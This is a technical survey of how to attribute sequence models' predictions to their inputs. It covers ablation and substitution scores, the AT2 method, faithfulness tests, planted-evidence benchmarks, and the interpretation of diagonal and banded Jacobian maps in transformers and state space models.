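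Deleting a token also shifts every later token one place to the left, so the measured effect includes the effect of the shift. Substituting another token avoids the shift, but the result depends on the substitute, since changing "dog" to "cat" is a different test from changing it to "of".

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid picking a substitute by averaging over all of them. Their score for a prompt token is

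$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{rest of prompt})\; P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } w)}.$$

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, weighting each by the model's probability for it in that position, given the words on both sides. An autoregressive model gives probabilities conditional only on earlier words, but Bayes' rule recovers the two-sided probability from the probability of the whole prompt with each w in place. Calculating the sum directly therefore requires running the model for every possible replacement at every position.

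Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 after the real prompt and 0.2 if "dog" is replaced with "baby", and no other word is plausible there. If the model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.7 given the rest of the prompt, the denominator is 0.48 and the score is log 1.25, or 0.22. If it assigns "dog" a probability of 0.99, the score drops to 0.007, even though replacing the word would still cut the response's probability by two thirds. The score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, so a predictable token scores near zero even when the response depends on it.

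### Removing several tokens at once

Removing one input at a time misses redundant evidence. If a text gives a name twice and the model needs only one mention, removing either mention changes nothing, so both score zero. The method also overstates the importance of clues that the model needs together. Removing either clue ruins the prediction, so each one's score reflects the entire drop.

Testing every combination is impossible, since a 1,000-token text has 499,500 pairs alone. The usual compromise is to remove random subsets. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The procedure divides the text into sources, which can be tokens or sentences, removes each source with probability one half, and records the probability of the model's original response. It repeats this with new random subsets, then fits a linear model that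 uses the presence or absence of each source to predict the recorded values. Each source's coefficient is its score.

In the capped example, the output is 1 if either input remains and 0 if neither does. Keeping x₁ raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, so x₁ scores 0.5, and so does x₂. Joint ablation therefore shows that both inputs matter, which single removals miss. But the scores don't show that either input alone is enough. The fitted model predicts that removing only x₁ from the full input would lower the output by 0.5, but the output would not change.

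Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran this procedure with 32 to 256 ablations per response. Each ablation requires a forward pass, and each new text requires a new set of ablations.

### How far back recurrent language models looked

An experimenter can also design the change to fit a particular question. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal et al. (2018) did this for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent models that were standard in language modelling before transformers. They trained LSTMs on news articles and Wikipedia, then altered the context only at test time. They measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which rises as predictions get worse.

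The first experiment removed all but the latest n tokens of context. Perplexity came within 1 percent of its full-context value at about 150 tokens for news and 250 for Wikipedia. Changing the size of the model or its training settings changed the perplexity but not this pattern. The amount of context the models used varied widely between words. They relied on only the last 10 tokens to predict a determiner such as "the", but used about 50 for frequent words and more than 200 for infrequent ones.

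Next they changed the order of the words. Shuffling a stretch of 20 tokens increased the loss a lot if it was the most recent stretch, and far less if it was further back. Shuffling or reversing all the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing them with a random passage increased it. The models were therefore still using which words had appeared that far back, but not their order.

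The type of word mattered as well. Removing all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 percent, compared with 17 percent for removing the same number of words at random. Beyond 20 tokens, only removing these content words had a sizeable effect.

A map of gradient lengths could not have separated word identity from word order. It gives each position one number and discards the gradient's direction. Swapping two words changes the embeddings at two positions, and the effects of those changes may cancel even if both positions have large gradients.

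Khandelwal and colleagues describe their measured losses as upper bounds, because a model trained on damaged text would probably perform better on it. The distances are also specific to small recurrent models trained on about two million words or fewer. Maiorca and colleagues measured gradients in more recent models and found substantial influence from much further back.

### Predicting ablation effects from attention weights

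Ablation would be much cheaper if its results carried over from one text to another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed a method called AT2 that runs the ablations once, on a training set, and learns to predict their effects from attention weights. The score of source i is

$$\tau(i) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where a(i) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the tokens of source i, averaged over the generated tokens, and θ is a learned coefficient for that head. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, or 64,000 forward passes. It chose the coefficients so that the total score of the sources left in the text correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original response.

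Learning a coefficient for each head helps because heads attend to different parts of the input, and a plain average mixes the useful heads with the rest. In one example, a model used a football report to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the three field-goal distances, while two heads in other layers attended to unrelated parts of the report.

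The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on document summaries and questions about documents, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model whose answers AT2 traced back to its earlier reasoning. The two measures were the drop in log-probability after removing the five top-scoring sources and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat the gradient norm and average attention, and it performed about as well as a linear model fitted with many ablations of the same text. Training AT2 on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself.

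AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. The backward pass was slower than the forward pass here, whereas Liu and colleagues found it faster. How long gradients take to compute, relative to a forward pass, depends on the implementation.

The comparison gives AT2 an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of random ablation that the test uses. That is reasonable if we want to know ablation effects. But the only gradient baseline was the sum of absolute gradient entries, which can't show that a source makes the response less likely, so we can learn little from the result about signed or integrated gradients.

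Outside these tests, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two passages among many. This helped more than selecting passages with 32 fresh ablations.

### Problems with ranking methods by deletion

Deletion tests use the same interventions to judge other methods, including gradients. These interventions all make the text strange, which may worsen the prediction even if the removed words were not evidence for it. A comparison between methods is fair only if removing the words each method selects damages the text equally.

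*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that this condition fails in a popular pair of tests. These tests treat each score as the probability of keeping a token, so a token with a score of 0.9 is kept nine times out of ten and otherwise replaced with a zero vector. A method that assigns higher scores on average therefore keeps more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and had a sufficiency score of 0.132, while gradient lengths kept 21 tokens and had a sufficiency score of only 0.087. Only one method beat the random scores, and it kept 62 tokens.

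The paper's remedy is to raise each method's scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the average from 0.53 to 0.70 without changing the ranking. The corrected test repeats this for shares from 5 to 95 percent and summarises the results as an area under a curve.

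With the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on both of the main models. Gradient lengths scored 0.500 with Llama and 0.467 with Mistral, against 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. The results were weaker for comprehensiveness, which tests the effect of removing the high-scoring tokens. Gradient lengths beat random scores by 0.10 with Llama, but by only 0.04 when one data set of yes-or-no questions is excluded. With Mistral, they scored slightly lower than random scores, at 0.490 against 0.499. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient lengths throughout, so the corrected test gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

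### How the verdict depends on the replacement

Deleting tokens and replacing them can damage an input in different ways, even when the number of tokens is the same. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares the two. It keeps the 20 percent of tokens that an attribution ranks highest and either deletes the rest or replaces them with random tokens from other examples. It then does the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that preserve less of the prediction than the attribution's selection, so 50 percent is chance.

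Their worked example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives a probability of 0.78 that the review is positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, which keeps (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79 percent, of the increase over the empty text. When random tokens replace the other words, the probability is 0.61 and only 39 percent of the increase remains. The win rate for the same two words falls from 92 to 68 percent.

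Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English classification tasks. For attention scores, switching from deletion to replacement moved 5 of the 28 results across the 55 percent threshold they treat as positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where attention's win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 percent. The gradient's win rate on the same task fell only from 83.7 to 83.4 percent. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but replacement gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews.

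Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50 percent, and 14 of those 18 used gradient scores. Basu and Chakraborty call such attributions anti-faithful. But all but one of the 18 had win rates between 39 and 50 percent, so most are more accurately described as no better than random. A gradient score also had the highest win rate in the English tests, 97.2 percent for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI under deletion, and 90.1 percent under replacement. Because the results vary this much, a test on one model and task is weak evidence about another.

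The wording of the prompt matters too. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate ranged from 15 to 69 percent across three prompts. But GPT-2 got only about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing among the three options, so it may have made little use of the text.

Fine-tuning a model on damaged text would make such inputs familiar to it, but Basu and Chakraborty object that this would test a different model from the one people use. They recommend reporting results for at least two kinds of damage and treating a large gap between those results as uncertainty about the attribution. This is sensible, but two unnatural interventions can agree without either reflecting how the model treats ordinary text.

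### Planting words that the model must use

Another way to test an attribution is to plant evidence in the data, so that the experimenter knows in advance which inputs should score highest. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial words to film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They enlarged each training set by 20 percent with examples in which the artificial words alone determined the label.

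They used three rules. In the simplest, one special word determined the label. In another, two special words both had to be present. In the last, the label depended on which of two special words came first. For the two-word rules, they also added single special words to ordinary examples so that one word alone would not predict the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules by testing them on texts labelled by the planted words. These models were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, which is chance. They could therefore conclude, without deleting any words, that the planted words must have driven the predictions.

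The score is precision, the share of the top one or two tokens (depending on the rule) that are planted words. The table gives the mean over three data sets and three rules for BERT and for a bidirectional LSTM. LIME, a joint-ablation method, here fits a linear model to 3,000 randomly masked copies of the text. The gradient methods differentiate the logit.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.98 | 0.61 |
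| Input times gradient | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, unknown-word replacement | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the plain gradient length beat every corrected gradient, and it also beat LIME, which measures real changes in the output. This counts against the claim that only interventions can be trusted. On the LSTM, the gradient length came last. With the two-word rules, it usually scored close to 0.5, the score for finding one planted word and missing the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

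Small details mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of each gradient vector, instead of taking its length, cut the precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. But increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference for integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

These results come from a single training run of each model, and all the models are two-way classifiers. A planted word that determines the label is also an unusually clear case. When a language model predicts the next word, the evidence may be spread over dozens of tokens, and a method that can find one decisive word could still misjudge how much each of many weaker ones contributes.

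### Planting a signal in a time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, added a class signal to numerical data. Each example had 50 features at 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells of background noise. They added 1 to certain cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Combining ten layouts of these cells with seven kinds of background process gave 70 data sets. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer models and reported results for those with an accuracy above 95 percent.

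They also ran a deletion test that avoids unfamiliar inputs. Because they had generated the data, they could replace a high-scoring cell with a new sample from the background process, which looks like any other noise cell. They could then compare the drop in accuracy with a direct count of how many high-scoring cells contained the signal.

The methods that caused the steepest drops in accuracy often had the lowest precision and recall. For example, with a convolutional model and a signal in the middle of the series, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, caused a steeper drop than DeepSHAP, a variant of SHAP. But DeepSHAP identified the signal cells better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.344, compared with 0.294 for SmoothGrad. A steep drop is therefore not good evidence of a correct map, even when the replacement values are realistic.

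No attribution method stood out across the benchmark, and methods that perturb the input did no better than gradients. The type of model mattered more than the method. For LSTMs, masking the top-ranked cells hurt performance about as much as masking random ones. The maps usually found the right time steps, but their common failure was to highlight almost every feature within them. The convolutional model's maps were much clearer when each time step had only one feature. This failure is therefore less of a concern for maps that give one score to each position.

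Ismail and colleagues improved the maps by combining gradients with interventions. They blanked out each time step, measured how much the whole saliency map changed, did the same for each feature, and multiplied the two results. For the convolutional model above, this raised the area for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399, but it required computing the map many times.

These data sets are imperfect as ground truth because the cells that contain the signal are not necessarily the cells the model uses. In the version with independent Gaussian noise, adding up just three signal cells classifies about 96 percent of examples correctly. In the larger layouts, more than 35 percent of the 2,500 cells contain the signal. A model could ignore nearly all of these and still pass the accuracy requirement, and a perfectly faithful map of that model would have very low recall. Low precision is stronger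 evidence against a map, but a trained model may also respond slightly to cells that contain only noise. Bastings and colleagues' design is stronger on this point because their models could not have succeeded without the planted words.

### Finding a password in a long prompt

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues planted a sentence containing a made-up password in thousands of tokens of unrelated text. They asked current kinds of language model for the password and checked that the models answered correctly. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total saliency score assigned to the instructions, the password sentence and the question.

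In prompts of about 1,000 tokens for LLaMA-2 7B, those parts made up 7.5 percent of the text. Gradient length gave them 11.5 percent of the score, input times gradient 12.2 percent and AT2 21.2 percent. At 4,000 tokens they made up 1.9 percent of the text, and their shares of the score fell to 2.3, 1.7 and 6.6 percent, respectively. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives. It searches for the biases that make the answer most likely, with a penalty on their total, and uses them as scores. This method gave those parts 41.8 percent of the score in the shorter prompts and 18.8 percent in the longer ones.

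A map can rank the tokens perfectly and still have a low hit ratio. If 990 irrelevant tokens score 0.01 each and 10 relevant ones score 0.3 each, the hit ratio is 23 percent. The penalty in Zhang and colleagues' method pushes unneeded tokens towards low scores, which helps on this measure in particular. The test also assumes that the unrelated text has no effect on the answer, though it may compete with the password for attention, in which case some of its score is correct.

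Their pruning test avoids both problems by using only the ranking and the model's answers. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the remaining text. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6 percent using gradient lengths, 81.2 percent using AT2 and 81.7 percent using the new method, compared with 45.5 percent when all tokens had equal scores. With 95 percent removed, accuracy was 10.1 percent using gradient lengths, 36.2 percent using AT2 and 51.2 percent using the new method. Gradient lengths were almost as good as the alternatives at identifying tokens the model didn't need, but much worse at identifying the few it needed most.

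## What a diagonal or near-diagonal map means

Many saliency maps of sequence predictors are brightest along the diagonal, which holds the effect of the latest input on each prediction. To tell whether the model predicts mainly from the latest input, we have to look at the entries off the diagonal, which differ widely among the maps people call diagonal. In some maps, those entries are all exactly zero. In others, each row is brightest on the diagonal but has a long tail, or the diagonal is the edge of a narrow band of recent inputs. People also use "diagonal" to describe a match between the words of a source text and those of an output, or bright blocks in the map of a long piece of reasoning.

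### Exact zeros off the diagonal

A predictor that looks up the latest word in a table of common next words has exact zeros off the diagonal. Concluding from such zeros that a predictor ignores its earlier inputs takes more than one map. Suppose J(t,s) is zero for every earlier s at every possible input. If we then hold x(t) fixed and gradually change the earlier inputs, the output's total change is the gradient added up along the way. That gradient is zero throughout, so the output never changes, which means the predictor ignores everything but the latest input.

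The proof relies on a connected domain. With x(t) fixed, the earlier inputs must be able to move continuously between any two settings, and the zeros must hold all along the route. The function

$$f(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

shows what can happen otherwise. Its slope is zero at every whole number, yet f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2. If every token's embedding were a whole number, the predictor y(t) = x(t) + f(x(t−1)) would have an exactly diagonal map for every text, but changing the previous token from 1 to 2 would raise the output by 1. Real token embeddings are isolated points too. Zeros at real texts, however many, therefore don't prove that replacing an earlier token would have no effect.

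Zeros at a single input are even weaker evidence that the predictor ignores the past. For y(t) = x(t)·x(t−1), the entry for x(t−1) equals x(t), so it is zero whenever x(t) is zero. The whole Jacobian block must also be zero, since one logit can have a zero gradient while others do not.

Nobody can compute gradients at every possible input, so in practice the proof that the zeros hold for all inputs comes from the architecture. An attention mask that blocks every earlier position guarantees them, and anyone can confirm this from the code. A computed zero may also be a rounding error. The smallest positive number in single precision is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so an influence that starts at 1 and halves at every step becomes exactly zero at lag 150.

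### The brightest entry can be a small share

A diagonal that is merely the largest entry says much less about memory, as a recurrence with a single number for its state shows:

$$h(t) = a\,h(t-1) + x(t).$$

Suppose the state starts at zero and is itself the forecast. Expanding the recurrence gives h(t) = x(t) + a x(t−1) + a² x(t−2) + …, so J(t,s) = a^(t−s), where t−s is the lag. For any a between 0 and 1, the diagonal entry is 1 and every other entry is smaller. The entries of a long row add up to almost 1/(1 − a), so the diagonal entry is about 1 − a of the row's total.

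The diagonal share doesn't measure how far back the rest of the row extends. For that we need an effective width, such as the smallest number of most recent inputs that together hold 90 percent of the row's total.

| a | Diagonal share of a long row | Entry at lag 10 | Effective width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.001 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.35 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.90 | 230 |

With a = 0.9, the map has a bright diagonal, but nine tenths of the influence comes from earlier inputs, including about 35 percent from lag 10 and beyond. With a = 0.5, half the influence is on the diagonal, and almost none comes from lag 10 and beyond.

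A related measure is the time constant, the number of steps after which a contribution has shrunk to 37 percent of its original size. *Naju* (2026), a paper on a state space model, gives it as 1/(−log a), or roughly 1/(1 − a) when a is close to 1. For a = 0.999 it is about 1,000 steps, but the memory continues past that point, with 13.5 percent of the contribution remaining after 2,000 steps.

Both the diagonal share and the effective width are worth reporting. A row with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.0005 on each of 1,000 earlier inputs has a diagonal share of 50 percent, the same as the recurrence with a = 0.5, but its effective width is 801 instead of 4. On a plot with an ordinary colour scale, the row would still appear to have the shorter memory, because its entries of 0.0005 are too faint to see, while the recurrence's entries of 0.5 and 0.25 at lags 1 and 2 would be visible.

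The diagonal share also depends on row length. It is always 100 percent in row 1, where the diagonal is the only entry, and with a = 0.9 it is still 24 percent in row 5. Averages that include many short rows make a model look more dependent on its latest input than it is.

### What residual connections add to the diagonal

In a transformer, part of the diagonal comes from the residual connections, which carry the latest input to the output at the same position without passing through attention, where it would share weight with earlier tokens.

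*Lost in the Middle at Birth* works out how this accumulates over many layers in an untrained model, where the attention weights are nearly equal. Position i then takes a plain average over the i positions it can see, and each layer acts on the sequence as

$$N = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha M.$$

M contains the averaging weights, the identity matrix I stands for the residual connection, and α is the weight of attention relative to it. After H layers, the influence of each input on the last position is the bottom row of N multiplied by itself H times. The calculation leaves out the feed-forward blocks, because they act on each position separately. For four tokens and two layers, the bottom row is:

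| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 (latest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention only (α = 1)** | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| **Equal parts attention and residual (α = 0.5)** | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

With attention alone, the latest token has the least influence. The first token has the most because after one layer every later position includes some of it, so it reaches the output by several routes. Adding the residual connection gives the latest token the largest entry in the map, even though the model is untrained.

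The route that uses only residual connections contributes (1 − α)^H, which here is 0.25 of the 0.39. This contribution shrinks quickly with depth. With 24 layers, it is 0.08 if α = 0.1 but less than one ten-millionth if α = 0.5. A deep transformer therefore won't always have a bright diagonal, and the diagonal's brightness depends on how much each layer's attention adds. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves a more general version for products of attention matrices mixed with the identity. A stronger residual connection shifts influence towards the latest token, and, under an assumption about the attention weights, each added layer shifts it towards the start of the sequence.

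The size of a diagonal entry also depends on the choice of output. If y(t) is an internal vector with 2,048 entries, an identity block alone has a Frobenius norm of about 45, even if most of what it copies never affects the prediction. If the output is a log-probability or a contrast between two tokens, the copied vector counts only as far as it changes that score. For these reasons, comparing one diagonal entry with another, or with the same entry in an untrained model, is more informative than comparing the diagonal with the rest of its row.

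### A token's share of its own vector in BERT

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the diagonal share in BERT, a 12-layer transformer. They differentiated the vector at each position with respect to every input embedding, took the size of each derivative, and divided it by the total for its row. They did this after every layer for 408 texts averaging 58 tokens.

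| After layer | Median diagonal share | Tokens that were not the largest contributor to their own vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An equal split over 58 tokens would give each one 1.7 percent. After the last layer, a token's share of its own vector is still about six times that, but nearly 90 percent of the row lies off the diagonal. This is close to the recurrence with a = 0.9, where the diagonal entry is the largest in the row but much smaller than the sum of the others.

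The remaining influence was mostly local. The nearest neighbours contributed the most at every layer, although distant tokens contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. One exception, which an average over all positions would hide, was the marker that BERT places at the start of a text and uses for classification. It drew mainly on the tokens around the boundary between the text's two sentences, about 30 positions away, which makes sense because BERT's training included judging whether one sentence follows another.

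Brunner and colleagues conclude that BERT learned to rely more on neighbouring tokens, because attention can reach any position equally well. This is a good argument about neighbours, but it doesn't apply to a token's contribution to the output at its own position, since residual connections make the diagonal stronger even before training.

A vector can still identify its original token when that token's share of the gradient is small. A linear probe identified the original token from its final vector 93 percent of the time, by picking the nearest match in the same text. The gradient share measures how much a vector responds to one input compared with the others, and even a modest response can be enough to identify the input.

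These percentages don't transfer directly to autoregressive models. BERT reads in both directions, so its rows include later tokens, and it was trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Other models should show the same qualitative pattern, with a visible diagonal, a much larger total away from it, and more mixing with depth.

### A narrow band of recent inputs

A model can depend on early inputs even when its map is bright only for the latest few. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* gives an early example. A simple recurrent network classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but its saliency map highlighted only the second clause. Given that clause alone, the network classified it as positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have made the classification negative, although it barely showed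 in the map. The paper attributes this to a limit of first derivatives, which only roughly approximate each word's contribution in a strongly nonlinear model.

For state space models there is a mathematical reason to expect a band. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that in a single layer

$$\left|\frac{\partial y(t)}{\partial x(s)}\right| \le C\,A_{\max}^{\,t-s},$$

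where C is a constant and A_max is the largest entry of any state matrix A(t). The theorem assumes that the inputs stay within a closed, bounded range, and that the layer's parameters vary smoothly and depend only on the current input. It also assumes that every A(t) is diagonal, with entries strictly between 0 and 1. Mamba and many related models meet these conditions.

The proof follows the one-state recurrence, since each of the t − s state updates between x(s) and y(t) multiplies a change in the state by at most A_max. The other factors, such as how strongly the input affects the state and how the state affects the output, are bounded and go into the constant C. Mamba's main innovation is to let the parameters depend on the input, but the bound still holds.

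But the theorem gives only an upper bound. If A_max is 0.9, the factor at lag 100 is 0.00003, but if A_max is 0.999, it is 0.90, which barely restricts the influence. A bound that falls with lag also doesn't prove that the influence falls steadily, since a recent input can have less influence than the bound allows.

The theorem also covers only one layer, while real models stack dozens. Suppose we feed the output of the recurrence with a = 0.9 into a second copy of itself. The combined entry at lag k is (k + 1) × 0.9ᵏ, because there are k + 1 ways to split a delay of k steps between the two layers. This entry rises from 1 on the diagonal to a peak of 3.9 at lags 8 and 9, so the map is brightest off the diagonal, and the decay after that is eventually exponential. The diagonal share drops from 10 to 1 percent.

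Measurements on real models show the band. Wang and colleagues found that influence decays roughly exponentially with distance in Mamba models of several sizes. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* also reports a strong recency bias in three Mamba models, using a score computed from their state-space matrices.

### Does the band predict behaviour?

Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding a sentence in a long document and asking models to retrieve it. The sentence contained a deliberate factual error, so the models couldn't answer from general knowledge. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the sentence was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the sentence was near the end and worse when it was near the beginning, as we would expect from a recency band. However, Mamba-Codestral is a model for programming code, so the two models differ in more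 than architecture.

A second experiment compared architectures trained on the same task. The models read CIFAR-10 pictures as sequences of 1,024 pixels and, at the end of each sequence, classified the picture as one of ten kinds of object. Wang and colleagues then replaced pixels at the beginning or end with random noise. The table gives the fall in each model's accuracy relative to its score on intact pictures. RWKV and H3 are architectures related to Mamba.

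| Model | Accuracy on intact pictures | Noise in last 32 pixels | Noise in first 32 | Noise in last 96 | Noise in first 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | −81% | −2% | −85% | −4% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | −68% | −2% | −71% | −3% |
| H3 | 65.4% | −13% | 0% | −27% | −1% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | −8% | −23% | −26% | −36% |

Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy to 12.6 percent, barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing, so Mamba is clearly very sensitive to its latest inputs. But those pixels are only the bottom row of the picture, which could hardly be enough to identify two thirds of the pictures correctly. Mamba must have been using pixels much further back, and the noise probably disrupted the state in which it had stored that evidence. The band correctly predicts where noise will lower accuracy the most, but it is a poor guide to where the evidence comes from.

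Late pixels can also act as evidence for a class when they look like part of a real picture. When Wang and colleagues replaced pixels at the beginning or end of the sequence with pixels from pictures of horses, the state space models classified the result as a horse far more often when the replacement was at the end. The transformer did so about equally often in both cases.

Altering the decay provides further evidence that it limits memory. Wang and colleagues fixed one entry of each state matrix at 1, so that part of the state never fades, and another at 0, so that part holds only the current input. They trained small Mamba models to read a list of key–value pairs and return the value for a given key. With 256 pairs and four layers, this change raised accuracy from 33.5 to 81.6 percent. In two-layer models, fixing only the entry at 1 raised accuracy from 36.0 to 56.4 percent. An ordinary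 saliency map can show that influence fades, but not whether the fading harms the predictions.

### Slower kinds of decay

Exponential decay isn't inevitable in a model with a state. Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, points out that in Mamba the surviving influence depends on a step size Δ that the model chooses for each token:

$$\exp\left(-\lambda \sum_{r=s+1}^{t} \Delta(r)\right),$$

where λ is a fixed rate. With λ = 1, a step size of 0.1 leaves 0.00005 of the influence after 100 tokens, but a step size of 0.001 leaves 0.90. Mamba can therefore almost stop its clock while it reads irrelevant text, which both preserves the state and keeps new material out. Influence falls exponentially with the lag only if the steps keep adding up in proportion to it. The weakness is that Mamba has to recognise which tokens are irrelevant, and it may fail when they resemble the relevant ones.

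Combining many decay rates can also preserve influence at long lags. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) notes that sums of exponentials can produce a power law, in which influence falls as a power of the lag. For example, if a model averages many one-state recurrences with values of a spread evenly between 0 and 1, the influence at lag k is close to 1/(k + 1). At lag 100, this is about 1 percent of the diagonal entry, over 300 times as much as with a = 0.9 alone. With a finite number of recurrences, the slowest-decaying one eventually dominates, and the decay becomes exponential again.

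Horbatko's own design, Sessa, gets a power law by putting attention inside the recurrence. Each new output is an ordinary attention signal plus a weighted average of all the earlier outputs, multiplied by a number γ between −1 and 1. An old input can then reach the present by many routes, some with a single step and others with hundreds. Horbatko proves that the influence at lag ℓ is at most a constant times

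$$\ell^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \gamma_{\max}\,c.$$

This holds if no weight in the average at step t exceeds c/t, the size of γ never exceeds γ_max, and γ_max times c is less than 1. The weights must therefore be spread widely over the earlier outputs. The proof also treats them as fixed.

For equal weights and γ = 0.5, a signal from the first step contributes 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125 to the next three outputs, and 0.056 to the output 100 steps later. The theorem again gives an upper bound, but Horbatko also constructs a case that achieves the power-law rate. In matched experiments, Sessa did best on the long-context benchmarks and was competitive with transformers and Mamba on short texts.

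Exponential and power-law decay are hard to tell apart in a colour plot, where both look like a bright diagonal that fades out. They are easier to distinguish in a graph of log influence against lag, where exponential decay gives a straight line and power-law decay gives a curve that flattens out.

### Comparing with an untrained model

A band in a trained model's map could come from the data, the architecture or the starting weights. The standard control comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which compared the maps of trained image classifiers with maps of the same networks after randomising their weights. If the two maps look alike, the map can't be evidence of what the network learned.

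"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a trained network's layers one after another, starting from the output. Maps of plain gradients changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same even when no trained weights were left. Maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient still showed the outline of a bird after many layers were randomised, because multiplying by the input puts the picture into the map. But the signs of their scores stopped matching the original almost immediately. A map may therefore look sensible because of the input.

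In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise them. The plain gradients of these networks again differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, so they do depend on a model's weights, but training isn't necessarily responsible for every pattern in a gradient map. Wang and colleagues found Mamba's exponential decay at initialisation and throughout training, and they note that Mamba's usual starting values speed up the decay. A band in a Mamba map therefore doesn't show that the model learned to use recent inputs. The band may have survived training because recent words are the most useful for predicting text, or because training couldn't remove it. Comparing the map with one from an untrained model can't distinguish these explanations.

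For transformers, comparing maps from before and after training shows what training added. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* computed the Jacobian of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, before training, over 2,048 tokens. Influence on the last position was high for the earliest tokens, low in the middle and highest for the latest token. The formula for equal attention weights predicted the ranking of positions with a correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference, so it can't explain the spike at the latest token.

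The trained version of the same model kept this broad U shape but added sharp spikes. The paper tested what the spikes were by joining 300-token excerpts from different documents without a separator. The trained model's spikes lined up with the joins, while the untrained model's curve stayed smooth. The spikes are therefore good evidence that the model learned to detect changes of topic or document. The U shape alone is not evidence of learning, because the untrained model has it too. In Meng and colleagues' speech models, by contrast, training changed the width of the profile.

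A useful control is to run the trained and untrained models on the same texts with the same reduction, repeating the untrained run with several sets of random weights. The differences in diagonal share and effective width then estimate what training changed. The equivalent of shuffling the labels would be to train the same architecture on text with its words in random order. If that model develops the same band, the word order of real text isn't needed to explain the band.

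### Diagonals between a source and an output

In a map with source words along one axis and output words along the other, a diagonal means that each output word depends most on the source word in the same position. The clearest early example is in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, which trained a model to reproduce sentences, using 4 million English sentences averaging 22.5 words. When the model was about to write "hate", its scores peaked around "hate" in the source.

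A diagonal map from a copying task shows nearly the opposite of a short memory. Suppose a next-token predictor reads a source of 22 words and then writes the copy directly after it. When it is about to write a given word, the matching source word is 21 positions behind the latest input. The full map of predictions against inputs therefore has a stripe parallel to the diagonal at lag 21, and every entry in the stripe is evidence of long-range influence. Cropping the map to source and output turns this stripe into a diagonal, so readers need to check the axes before interpreting it.

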